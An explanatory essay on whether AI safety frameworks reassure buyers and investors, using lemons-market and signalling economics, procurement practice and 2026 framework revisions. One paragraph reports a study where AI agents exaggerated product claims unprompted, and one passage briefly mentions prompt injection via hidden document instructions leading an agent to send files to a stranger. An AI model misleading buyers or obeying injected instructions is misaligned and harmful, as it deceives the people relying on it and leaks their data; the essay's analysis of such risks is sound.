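# AI safety policies as selling points to companies, governments and investors

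## Published safety policies and the people who read them before paying

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. The frameworks deal mainly with abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and mostly leave aside everyday faults like wrong answers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the leading developers, each publish a framework, as do at least nine other companies.

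These developers also sell access to their models to companies and government agencies, and they raise money from investors. Customers and investors can read a developer's framework before they pay, and a reputation for caution may help the developer win contracts or raise funding. It is much less clear whether customers and investors give developers a reason to keep their frameworks substantive. Developers have a standing commercial reason to loosen them, because a strict framework can delay or stop a product.

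### What a framework contains

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed such policies in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' policies part by part. Nine of the companies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer must add protections. Eleven describe measures against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. All twelve describe safeguards on released models and some form of oversight. Nine state conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

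The first threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, for example, covers known kinds of chemical and biological weapon. A model crosses it if the model can significantly help people with a basic technical background (Anthropic's example is an undergraduate science or engineering degree) to make or obtain, and then use, such weapons that could do catastrophic damage. A separate threshold for new kinds of weapon concerns help to a well-funded team that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists.

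The policy has two columns next to the threshold. The first lists what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors, which is to keep its protections against this danger at least as strong as the ones it already has. These include classifiers, separate AI programs that screen what users type and what the model answers, with exemptions for trusted users. They also include a continuing search for jailbreaks, the tricks by which users get round a model's restrictions, and Anthropic pays outsiders who find one. In the second column, Anthropic says any leading developer should be able to make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. Anthropic expects to meet that standard itself but does not guarantee it.

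Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its experts run tests, weigh the results with other evidence and write up their case in a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months with some redactions. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the report and decide whether development and release go ahead. The board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, are told afterwards. Anthropic needs their explicit approval only when its case relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose much of the risk anyway. The Responsible Scaling Officer also reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, which is one of the few ways the policy directly involves sales.

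Anthropic aimed to build, by January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers that would at least match all its paid outsiders combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives 6 October 2026 as the completion date, after a comparison with bounty programmes that ran from April to September. Outsiders can see the goal, the deadline and the result, but Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal.

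Other developers set different thresholds for the same danger. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level when it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release. At the "Critical" level, where a model could, for instance, help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be. An internal group of company leaders makes recommendations, top management accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its threshold more loosely, as help to "low to medium resourced actors" that adds to expected harm "at severe scale". Google DeepMind runs early-warning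 tests meant to trigger an alert before a model reaches the threshold, and leaves approval to "the appropriate governance function" without naming it.

Models do cross these thresholds. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra had reached that level and needed stronger safeguards, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. Between the two announcements, OpenAI disclosed that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anyone who had paid in reliance on the 2025 text learned that a developer can revise a framework just as it starts to apply. The rewrite may well be an improvement, however, since the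 2025 text left the safeguards for the Critical level unspecified.

Outside reviewers complain mostly of vagueness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded twelve frameworks, found many commitments too imprecise for anyone to tell whether the company had kept them. A company that copied the best existing practice on every point would score 54%, three times the median. Several developers then published fuller versions, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) found that frameworks still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear explanation of who makes decisions. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, so its severity is unsurprising, but its point about numbers is easy to confirm, since Anthropic's weapons threshold has none.

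### Where the frameworks came from

Anthropic published the first framework, version 1.0 of the RSP, on 19 September 2023. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. OpenAI followed late that year with a trial version, under which it would release only models that scored "medium" or lower for risk after safeguards, and would develop further only those that scored "high" or lower. Google DeepMind published its first version on 17 May 2024. The same month, at a government summit on AI in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to write frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had not published one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Legislators in California, New York and the European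 Union have since built on the idea. Companies keep revising their frameworks, and Anthropic's has gone through nine versions, five of them in 2026.

### Framework, usage policy, system card and certificate

A buyer who asks a developer about safety may receive any of several documents, which are easy to confuse. They differ mainly in the kind of harm they cover.

Safety frameworks address harm on a very large scale. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A chatbot misquoting a bank's interest rates or a leak of one hospital's records falls far below that threshold. OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements. It sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a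 single incident. A customer who asks OpenAI for "the framework" could reasonably get either document.

A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a supplier's models, unlike the framework, which binds the developer. Anthropic keeps the two separate and describes its usage policy as covering concerns other than catastrophe. They overlap in one respect, because catching customers who break the usage policy is one of the safeguards Anthropic has in mind for the weapons threshold.

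Unlike a safety framework, which is a standing promise, a system card reports on one model. The developer publishes it at release, with the tests it ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. A card's conclusion can differ from what the developer tells investors. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective shareholders in an amended S-1 (the registration statement a company files before selling shares to the US public) that it had met the RSP threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. Yet in the system card for its newest model, dated the day before, it judged that this model had not met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's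 research.

Security certificates carry more weight than the other documents because they come from outside the company. OpenAI has certification under ISO 27001, an information security standard, and undergoes SOC 2 audits, in which an independent accountant reports on a company's controls over security and related matters. These checks overlap somewhat with the framework, because OpenAI's security programme protects model weights as well as customer data. But an auditor can approve every control in that programme without assessing whether the model could help someone make nerve gas.

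| Document | Harm it addresses | Who would suffer it | Payer with a private reason to care |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework | Catastrophe: mass-casualty weapons, major cyberattacks, AI beyond human control | The public, nearly all of them strangers to the sale | Investors, if a disaster or a halted release would sink the company; agencies responsible for security |
| Usage policy | Misuse of a model by customers | The targets of the misuse | Buyers whose intended use lies close to a forbidden one |
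| System card | Faults and dangerous abilities of one model | That model's users, people its output affects and, for the gravest risks, the public | Companies and agencies about to deploy that model |
| Security certificate or report | Theft or exposure of data, failures of service | The customer and the customer's own clients | Corporate customers; agencies that hold sensitive records |

Customers have a less direct private reason to care about the framework than about the other policies. A customer will pay for good security because it would have to explain a leak to its own clients, but if a supplier's biological safeguards fail, the customer bears roughly the same share of the damage as everyone else, whether or not it bought anything. It might still care about the framework because the supplier could have to withdraw a model on which the customer's business depends, or because a serious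 framework may be a sign of a well-run company. The second reason is limited, since a buyer who wants only a sign of good management may be content to know that a framework exists.

### Three kinds of payer and one test

Corporate customers decide which supplier to sign with and whether to renew. They want a service that works, keeps their data safe and stays available.

Government buyers decide who gets a contract and on what terms. An agency answers to the public, which a catastrophe would harm, so in principle it has more reason than any company to read a supplier's safety framework closely. But some agencies want to use AI in ways that a usage policy forbids, which makes the supplier's caution an obstacle to the purchase.

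Investors decide whether to buy shares, and at what price. A disaster could destroy the value of their shares, but they can lose no more than they put in, while harm on the scale that OpenAI describes could exceed the company's value many times over. Caution also costs them money, since an unreleased model earns nothing.

For each of these payers, a policy works as assurance, meaning evidence that gives an outsider justified confidence in a claim about safety, if a material change in its content or in the developer's adherence to it would change the payer's decision. If only the policy's existence matters, it just meets a formal requirement. Suppose a purchasing form includes the question "Do you publish a policy on catastrophic risk?" Anthropic could have answered yes in 2025 and again after the rewrite of February 2026, which turned its strictest standards from unilateral commitments into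 recommendations for the whole industry, so a buyer relying on that form would not have noticed the change.

The word "material" matters because small departures are routine. In a review of the RSP's first year, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in both cases. A buyer could overlook the delay and still worry about the weak tests, since a test that understates a model's ability can fail to show that the model has crossed a threshold.

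It also matters whether the payer's response encourages the developer to tighten its framework or loosen it. An investor who sells because a developer held back a profitable model has clearly taken the framework's content into account, but the sale gives the developer a reason to loosen the framework.

A company's compliance with its safety framework is harder to judge than the framework's content. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, distinguish whether a company complies with its framework from whether the framework is adequate to the risk. A customer, government or investor seeking assurance would need to know both. They can at least read the framework and form a view of its adequacy. But Homewood and colleagues note that the staff who carry out the framework know far more about compliance than customers and governments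 do, and often more than the company's own board.

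## Why buyers may discount a safety promise they cannot check

Since 1970, economists have studied markets in which sellers know more than buyers. Their early work found that when buyers cannot tell good suppliers from bad ones, they pay both the same, so good suppliers have little reason to spend more on quality.

### Lemons and signals

The American economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to explain why buyers discount quality they cannot check. The seller knows whether a car is sound or a "lemon" that will soon break down, but the buyer has to guess. A sensible buyer therefore offers what an average car is worth. Owners of sound cars find that price too low and don't sell, which lowers the average quality of the cars on sale. Buyers then reduce their offers, and owners of fairly good cars drop out too. Economists call this loss of good sellers adverse selection. Kido and Ohtsubo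 (2026), in *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms*, add that the problem is worse in online markets because buyers cannot inspect the goods or get to know the seller in person.

*Toolflation* (2026) describes a case in which AI agents wrote the sales descriptions for competing software tools. The agents exaggerated without being told to, though only mildly in sixteen of the twenty markets. Where exaggeration was severe, buyers chose by position in the list. The most capable tool won less than a fifth of the choices, while tools that answered almost nothing won between a quarter and two fifths. Every seller had the same incentive to exaggerate, so only the sellers' own restraint protected buyers in the mild markets. An AI developer might likewise follow its safety framework because its staff believe in it, but buyers cannot see that restraint and so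 have no good way to pay for it.

More disclosure would help buyers, but a developer can hardly publish everything about its safeguards. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) sets up a user study of a lemons market in which some bad AI systems score as well as good ones on measured accuracy. Rational buyers reject any system with a poor score, so the only bad systems they might choose are those with good scores, and full disclosure would let them identify those too. But Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret, which is part of their case for outside audits.

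Michael Spence, another American economist, proposed a different solution a few years after Akerlof. A good seller can send what economists call a costly signal, by doing something that a bad seller would find too expensive to copy. Spence's example was education. An employer cannot see how able an applicant is, but able people find studying easier, so a degree can show that they are able even if they learned nothing useful. Employers would learn nothing from a degree that took everyone the same effort, however great, because able and less able people would have equal reason to get one.

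Publishing a safety framework is a weak signal because a careful developer and a careless one can write the same document for about the same money. At least twelve companies have now published one. Following a framework is more expensive when the developer has to pay for thorough tests, turn away customers or hold back a finished model. Buyers can observe some of this, such as a late release, but they cannot easily tell a delay for safety from an ordinary engineering delay that the developer attributes to safety.

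### A worked example

Suppose customers will pay an extra 10 to a supplier they trust to follow its safety policy. Publishing the policy costs the supplier 1, and following it costs another 6. If the supplier breaks the policy and someone finds out, it loses 20 in cancelled business and damaged reputation. A supplier that publishes nothing earns no premium and has none of these costs, so it nets 0.

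A supplier that keeps its promise nets 10 − 1 − 6 = 3. One that breaks it saves the 6 but risks losing the 20, so on average it nets 9 minus 20 times the chance of being caught. If that chance is 10%, breaking the promise nets 7. The two choices are equally profitable at 30%, and below that a supplier interested only in money will break its promise.

Suppose buyers expect only 40% of the suppliers with a policy to keep it. They will then pay every supplier with a policy the same 4, which is 40% of the premium, because they cannot tell which ones keep it. A supplier that keeps its promise now loses 3 (4 − 1 − 6 = −3).

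| Chance of being caught | Keeping the promise, premium of 10 | Breaking it, premium of 10 | Keeping the promise, premium of 4 | Breaking it, premium of 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 3 | 7 | −3 | 1 |
| 20% | 3 | 5 | −3 | −1 |
| 30% | 3 | 3 | −3 | −3 |
| 40% | 3 | 1 | −3 | −5 |

With the lower premium, an honest supplier does better by publishing nothing, while a dishonest one still profits if its chance of being caught is below 15%. If honest suppliers withdraw, the share of promises kept drops below 40% and the premium shrinks again, as in Akerlof's car market. In this example, an honest supplier can profit from a promise only if buyers expect at least 70% of suppliers to keep their word.

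The break-even point of 30% does not depend on the premium, because honest and dishonest suppliers both collect it. More trust from buyers makes publishing a policy more profitable without giving suppliers more reason to keep it. A supplier compares the 6 it would save by breaking the policy with the 20 it might lose if caught, so only a higher chance of detection or a heavier penalty changes its choice. Audits could make detection more likely, and fines and lawsuits could increase the penalty. If the penalty were 40, the break-even point would fall to 15%.

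The example leaves out an option that real developers have, which is to change the policy. A supplier that loosens its promise shortly before it becomes expensive to keep saves much of the 6 without breaking the promise. Anthropic and OpenAI both rewrote their frameworks in 2026. They may have had good reasons, but a buyer has to allow for a rewrite even from a supplier that has never broken a promise.

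### Whose losses the customer pays to avoid

The example so far depends on customers being willing to pay extra for a safety promise they believe. Customers do pay to avoid their own losses. In an interview for Stanford's business school (McDowell, 2026), Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said that no business wants the company's model Claude to "hallucinate more" (make more things up). But when the interviewer asked what she meant by safety, she started with chemical and biological weapons and cyberwarfare, which threaten customers no more than anyone else.

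Economists call harm to people outside a deal an externality. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a safeguard costs 5 and prevents expected harm of 100, of which the developer's customers would have suffered 2. The safeguard is worth far more to the public than it costs, but the customers together would pay at most 2 for it, even if an audit left them no doubt that it worked.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described an early version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He expected Anthropic to block a narrow range of weapons-related tasks without making its models less commercially viable. On that view, a weapons safeguard works best commercially when paying customers never notice it.

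Some customers do notice safeguards. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei as saying that Anthropic's biological safeguards are strict enough for biologists to joke about them, and that rivals sometimes use this to sell against the company. A biology laboratory doing harmless work has good reason to prefer a supplier that refuses fewer requests. For that buyer the safeguard is a defect, so a more credible promise to keep it would make the product less attractive.

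*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine how much safety a market would provide if the harm fell on paying customers. In this setup, one company provides an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to run a chatbot. When the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency suffers reputational damage or pays the penalty, and the provider suffers nothing directly. The provider still has a reason to invest in safety, because it can charge more for a safer model.

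The companies move in a fixed order. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each firm then negotiates its own fee with the provider, decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes, and finally chooses how much to produce in competition with the others. Each firm's cost per unit of output, leaving aside what it pays for access to the model, is

$$c = a + \frac{b}{(k + n^{\rho})^{\beta}}$$

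Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and *b* is the size of the extra cost from accidents that better training could prevent. *k* is the amount of safety data the firm has, and *n* is the amount the provider has, including a small allowance for the safety of the untouched model. The exponent *ρ* lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks the provider's contribution, because general data fits a firm's task less well than the firm's own data does. The exponent *β* sets how quickly accidents decline as data accumulates.

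Suppose *ρ* is one half and *β* is 1. If the provider has 100 units of data, they count as 10, and a firm that adds 10 of its own has an effective total of 20, so accidents cost it *b*/20. If the provider increases its data to 400 units, they count as 20. If 20 was the most the firm found worth paying for, it stops adding its own data, and the total stays at 20 instead of rising to 30. In Tsoy's model, more investment by the provider never lowers the total, but it may only replace the firms' own contributions.

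Tsoy finds that competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the whole industry's profits. When one travel agency reduces its accident costs, it can expand and take business from the others. Those sales are a gain for the agency but largely cancel out across the industry. With five firms whose products are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), the formulas imply that a given cut in costs is worth about 2.3 times as much to the firm that makes it as to the industry. This does not mean that the firms provide too much safety for the public, since industry profit excludes harm to anyone else.

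The provider may invest too little in safety even by the industry's own standard. It pays for the training before the fee negotiations begin, and in each negotiation the firm keeps part of the benefit. The firms would gain as a group by paying the provider to do more, but none offers to because each bargains separately. In one simple case, the firms pay by subscription, have the same bargaining strength as the provider and still do some safety training themselves. If *ρ* is again one half, the provider then gathers only a quarter of the safety data that would maximise the industry's profit. The provider has more reason to invest when it has more customers, because one round of training benefits all of them. When Tsoy adds rival providers in an appendix, fees fall but investment in safety stays the same.

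This analysis is theoretical and uses no data from real companies. It assumes that AI does not let one firm drive the others out of business, and that the firms know how much the provider has invested when they negotiate. The provider therefore underinvests even without a lemons problem, and hidden quality would presumably make the underinvestment worse.

Tsoy says the model covers "lower-impact errors" and excludes catastrophic risks, which are the main subject of safety frameworks. Applying the formula to those risks goes beyond its intended use, but may help explain why the difference matters. In the formula, commercial pressure for safety comes from *b*, the preventable accident costs that fall on the provider's customers. If a harm falls almost entirely on strangers and brings the customers no penalties, *b* is close to zero, and neither the provider nor the firms have a commercial reason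 to train against it.

### When an unaudited promise is believable

Markets for used goods have not collapsed, which suggests that buyers and sellers find ways around the lemons problem, such as relying on reputation. A seller who expects to be in business next year has something to lose by lying today, and buyers who know this can reasonably believe a claim that nobody has checked.

Kido and Ohtsubo studied a market that has both seller reputations and outside certification. They collected 960,029 listings of Pokémon trading cards on eBay, posted by 60,386 sellers in the second half of 2025. A card's value depends on its condition, which a buyer cannot verify from the listing. Sellers could pay a professional grading company to certify the card, describe its condition themselves for free, or make no claim. They chose certification in 4% of listings, their own description in 33% and no claim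 in 63%. Kido and Ohtsubo compared these choices with each card's market price and with a reputation score based on buyers' feedback.

Sellers with better reputations relied more on their own descriptions, and sellers of more valuable cards relied more on certification. Buyers appear to have taken reputation into account. Among sold cards that sellers had graded themselves, a one-point rise in the seller's reputation score was associated with a roughly 8% higher price, relative to the market price. Among sold cards that were certified, the same rise was associated with a price about 7% lower. Kido and Ohtsubo had expected reputation to make no difference to the price of certified cards, and they suggest that well-regarded sellers accept lower profit margins on these cards to sell more of them.

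Their explanation resembles the worked example above, except that a false claim is always discovered after the sale. In their illustration, buyers assume that 30% of cards are good, so a bad card with no claim sells for 0.3 times the value of a good one. A seller who lies about it gets the full value, a gain of 0.7 times that value, but then loses half of its reputation score, which runs from 0 to 1. A seller with a perfect reputation therefore does better to be honest as long as a good card is worth less than about 0.71. For a seller with half that reputation, the limit is about 0.36. Above the limit, buyers only partly believe the seller, and an honest seller of sufficiently valuable cards does better to pay for a certificate.

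The listings fit this account, but they cover one market at one point in time and cannot prove that reputation caused the higher prices. In Kido and Ohtsubo's model, buyers do not believe a seller with little reputation because it has little to lose by lying. Without certification, a newcomer may therefore never earn the trust it needs, though Kido and Ohtsubo could not test this implication.

Large AI developers seem well placed to benefit from a good reputation, because they sell to the same customers month after month and many of those customers could move to a competitor. A developer caught hiding a dangerous test result could lose a great deal of future business, so an unaudited safety framework is not necessarily meaningless.

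Reputation supports promises about faults that customers can see, such as wrong answers and service failures, much better than it supports promises about catastrophe. Someone who buys a scratched card can see the scratch and leave a bad review, but a company can use an AI model for years without learning whether the developer properly tested its ability to help with weapons. Brundage and colleagues observe that users and investors bear risks from AI systems that they have little ability to scrutinise. If a safeguard does fail, the victims may never have bought anything from the developer, so they cannot respond by taking their business elsewhere.

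A promise is also harder to trust when the seller has more to gain by breaking it. In the card market, a seller's reputation supports a claim only up to a certain value. A developer gives up little by following a safety framework while its models are well below the danger thresholds, and gives up the most when it has a powerful new model that its competitors lack. A record of keeping easy promises is therefore only modest evidence that the developer will keep one that could make it lose its lead.

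### Anthropic's argument from the market

Anthropic's leaders have long argued that customers reward safety. In the Stanford interview, Daniela Amodei said that most of the company's revenue comes from businesses, that businesses are rightly averse to risk, and that it is "really good for business to be safe". Dario Amodei told Fortune (2026) that the company's emphasis on safety had reassured corporate buyers that its models were less risky than its competitors'. Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, also wrote in the headline of *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* that the company's position was helping it "win over big business".

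The argument is plausible for the kind of safety those buyers have in mind. Daniela Amodei's examples were made-up answers, harmful outputs and unpredictable behaviour, all of which cost customers money. A customer could value protection from these without ever reading the RSP. The Amodeis have an obvious interest in the claim, though they have qualified it. Daniela Amodei said the two goals were completely aligned "until pretty recently" and that the tension is now about time. Customers wanted Anthropic's most capable class of model, Mythos, and the company had to tell them to wait while it worked on the risks. She called this uncomfortable. Her brother admitted in February 2026 that the company struggles to balance safety with commercial pressure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (2026).

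Dario Amodei's other argument, the "race to the top", relies on competitors more than on customers. He says Anthropic raises the standard for the whole industry by showing that a company can build AI responsibly and still succeed. His main example at the Council on Foreign Relations was the RSP, and he said the other companies "all followed suit" within a few months. OpenAI did, but Google DeepMind took eight months, and many others made their commitment at the government-organised Seoul summit. Political pressure may explain their frameworks just as well as Anthropic's example does. Competitors can also publish a similar policy without following it, just as any supplier in the worked example can spend 1 on publishing and skip the 6 for doing what the policy says.

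In October 2026, Amodei offered evidence that Anthropic does bear the larger cost. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, had listed nine ways the company fell short of its principles, and Amodei replied with nine decisions that he said had hurt it commercially and improved safety. Constantin reports that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Until then, only a small group of cyber defence partners could use them. Amodei thought the company had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead. He also listed its refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies and its role in California's AI safety law.

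In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the reply as a claim to have sent "plenty of costly signals". Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions were expensive and rejects the idea that they were a scheme, but thinks other legitimate considerations compelled Anthropic to make several of them. Calvin's list included the February rewrite of the RSP, which Amodei defended as necessary for flexibility. A buyer reading the two lists together could reasonably conclude that Anthropic makes real sacrifices for safety and wants to decide case by case which ones to make.

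*Two Anthropics*, a commentator's essay, treats an earlier decision as the signal that required the greatest sacrifice. In November 2023, after dismissing Sam Altman, OpenAI's board offered Amodei the job of chief executive or a merger with Anthropic, and he turned down both. The refusal is decent evidence about Amodei's motives, although he already ran a growing company of his own. It is much weaker evidence about whether Anthropic will comply with a policy that it can rewrite.

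The appeal to sacrifice is in tension with the claim that safety is good for business. If customers already paid for the safeguards, keeping them would be no sacrifice, and even a careless competitor would adopt them for the money. Both claims can be true if customers pay for reliability while Anthropic itself pays for protection against catastrophe. They can also both be true if a delay loses sales this year and earns trust that brings in more sales later. But a careless developer could earn the same trust with the same delay. The delay works as a signal in Spence's sense only if it is worth more to a careful developer, either because that developer cares about the harm the delay prevents or because it expects to keep behaving in a way that justifies the trust.

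Amodei also says that the race to the top works far better when the company pursuing it is among the makers of the most capable models. That gives Anthropic a principled reason to limit what it sacrifices for safety. If a safeguard would make the company fall behind the leaders, it could drop the safeguard and sincerely believe it was protecting its influence over other companies' safety practices. A customer relying on the RSP would have to guess where that limit lies.

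## How companies vet an AI supplier before signing

A customer who wants to know how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety has to start by reading its Responsible Scaling Policy, but few people involved in a typical corporate purchase have a reason to do so. A large company typically draws up a shortlist, invites bids, sends out questionnaires on security and AI, has lawyers review the terms, runs a trial, signs a contract and later decides whether to renew, though the order varies. Different departments handle these steps, and each asks for documents about the risks it is responsible for.

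Companies start using a good deal of AI without any of these steps. In a report for the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 500 American decision-makers and estimated that 27% of spending on AI applications started with individual users instead of central purchasing, almost four times the share for ordinary software. The share could be close to 40% if it included employees who pay for ChatGPT with their own credit cards. In such cases, the company may not ask the supplier for any documents until hundreds of staff already use the tool.

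### Shortlists and bids

Engineers often choose which suppliers to consider. *Harnessing Enterprise Value* (2026), by the venture firm Madrona, uses a survey of 150 senior decision-makers that another venture firm conducted for it. In that survey, 41% of companies mainly found AI tools through research by their own technical staff. Companies narrow the field using public leaderboards such as LM Arena, according to SaaStr, a site for people who sell business software, which cites a survey of 100 chief information officers by the venture firm a16z (2025). On LM Arena, people vote on which of two anonymous answers is better. Some analysts' rankings are broader. Forrester (2024), for example, compared ten developers on 21 criteria covering their products, strategy and market presence.

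A buyer drawing up a shortlist of AI suppliers relies mostly on public material, such as benchmark scores, prices and perhaps a system card. A safety framework is also public, but it is of little use at this stage because it contains no scores to compare.

Some companies then issue a request for proposals (RFP), which states their requirements and invites suppliers to bid. Business buyers surveyed for Responsive's *Inside the Buyer's Mind* (2025) called the supplier's RFP response the most critical factor in their final decision. Responsive sells software for writing these responses, and all 350 respondents worked at organisations that issue at least ten RFPs a year, so other companies may care less about them. EMARKETER, a research firm that summarised the survey, notes that these buyers evaluate AI through teams across the organisation instead of a central board. Each team can then assume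 that another team is handling catastrophic risk.

Computer Weekly's *Security pros should prepare for tough questions on AI in 2026* gives an example of a request bidders can expect, in which the buyer asks them to describe their controls for generative AI, including data sovereignty (where data is held and whose laws apply), human oversight, model accountability and legal compliance. Torossian (2026), in *What Procurement Asks AI Vendors Now*, a short article on a public relations trade site, lists similar subjects: where data is stored, where training data came from, how often the model makes things up, and bias. A developer could attach its framework to an answer about accountability, but it could answer all of these questions fully without one.

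The bidder often didn't develop the model behind its product. Tully and colleagues found that companies bought 76% of their AI applications ready-made in 2025, and many of those products run on another company's model. A hospital that buys note-taking software may never deal with the developer whose safety framework covers the underlying model.

### The rise in requests for red-team reports

One statistic suggests that buyers are becoming more demanding. 8% of corporate requests for proposals for AI now require a red-team report, up from 1.6% a year earlier, according to *AI越来越聪明，大模型却要为安全买单了* (张, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. In red-teaming, testers attack a system as an opponent would to find out how it fails. The article takes the figure from the 16 July 2026 episode of *B2B SaaS Talks*, which attributed it to a "pulse survey", or quick poll, by the research firm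 Gartner.

The figure is therefore third-hand, and it comes without a sample size or the wording of the question. In a small poll, a few answers could produce the whole increase. If Gartner had asked 125 companies each time, two would have required a report the first time and ten the second. That same week, on 17 July, Gartner's *GPT-Red Is Setting the Tone* (Schmidt and Xu, 2026) advised people who manage AI products that suppliers with robust automated red-teaming "will earn trust", but its public summary gives no figure for RFPs.

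Even if the figure is right, 92% of RFPs did not require a red-team report. Such a report also differs from a framework because it describes how a particular system held up under attack. A corporate buyer probably cares most about attacks on its own business, such as a document with hidden instructions that trick an AI agent into sending files to a stranger. Still, requiring a report is closer to assurance than asking whether a policy exists, because test results can show that a system failed.

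### Questionnaires, SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001

The security department usually sends its own questionnaire. Many companies start from a standard one. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes one with more than 250 yes-or-no questions on topics such as encryption, staff access and backups. In 2025 it published a counterpart for AI, which covers threats including poisoned training data, stolen models, leaks of sensitive information and service failures. Safety frameworks also cover model theft, so a developer's answers on that topic may draw on the same work.

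Suppliers answer many of these requests in advance on a trust page, a website that lists their certificates and lets customers ask for the confidential reports behind them. Buyers may look there for documents such as a SOC 2 report and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

The criteria for a SOC 2 report come from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report covers security, and the supplier chooses whether to include the others. The supplier describes its system and its controls, and an independent accountant tests them. A Type 1 report covers how well the controls were designed as of a given date. For a Type 2 report, which buyers generally prefer, the accountant also checks whether the controls worked over several months. If the supplier says that a manager must approve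 access to customer data, the accountant picks some cases from those months and looks for the approvals.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. The organisation must have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, consider how its systems could affect individuals and society, audit itself and correct what it finds. It must also explain which of the standard's listed controls it applies and which it leaves out. An outside certifier checks all this, issues a certificate that lasts three years, and usually returns every year.

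The standard lets each organisation decide how much risk is acceptable. A developer with strict thresholds for dangerous abilities and one with loose thresholds could both be certified, as long as each manages its risks as the standard requires.

A developer's framework may require tests for dangerous abilities before every release. If staff skipped them once to meet a deadline, the SOC 2 accountant would have no reason to notice unless the developer had listed the tests among its controls. The ISO certifier might notice if the framework was part of the management system under review and the certifier checked that release. If staff ran weak tests instead, probably neither would notice, because neither repeats the tests. Anthropic found weak tests of this kind in its review of the RSP's first year.

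A developer can ask accountants to add criteria to its SOC 2 report, and it can include its safety framework in the scope of its ISO certificate. A buyer who wants to rely on either document would need to ask exactly what the auditor covered.

### Legal review and the trial

Lawyers and compliance staff can stop a purchase that the engineers want. PYMNTS's *The Best Enterprise AI System Is One CFOs Are Allowed to Use* (2026) describes how a company may pass over the most capable model because these staff will not approve it for sensitive work. In its account, their main concern is what happens to data after an employee types it in. They review the supplier's data processing agreement and may insist on zero data retention, which means the supplier does not store the customer's inputs and outputs. That term can conflict with safeguards if the developer needs stored conversations to detect misuse,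 so the developer's safety framework may matter even to lawyers who are not concerned with catastrophic risk.

Madrona's respondents ranked requirements for security, privacy and compliance second among the reasons trials had failed to lead to full use, after the difficulty of integration. Disappointment with the product ranked sixth. But when a trial succeeded, the most common reason was that staff liked the tool, which 65% of buyers placed among the top three.

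When a company trials a model, "safety" usually means the quality of the model's outputs. Gartner's *How to Evaluate LLMs Amid Disruptions Like DeepSeek* lists "safety and bias detection" among the things to evaluate, and explains it as finding and reducing risks in outputs. A company can test for those risks with its own documents and staff, but it can't sensibly test whether the model would help someone make a pathogen.

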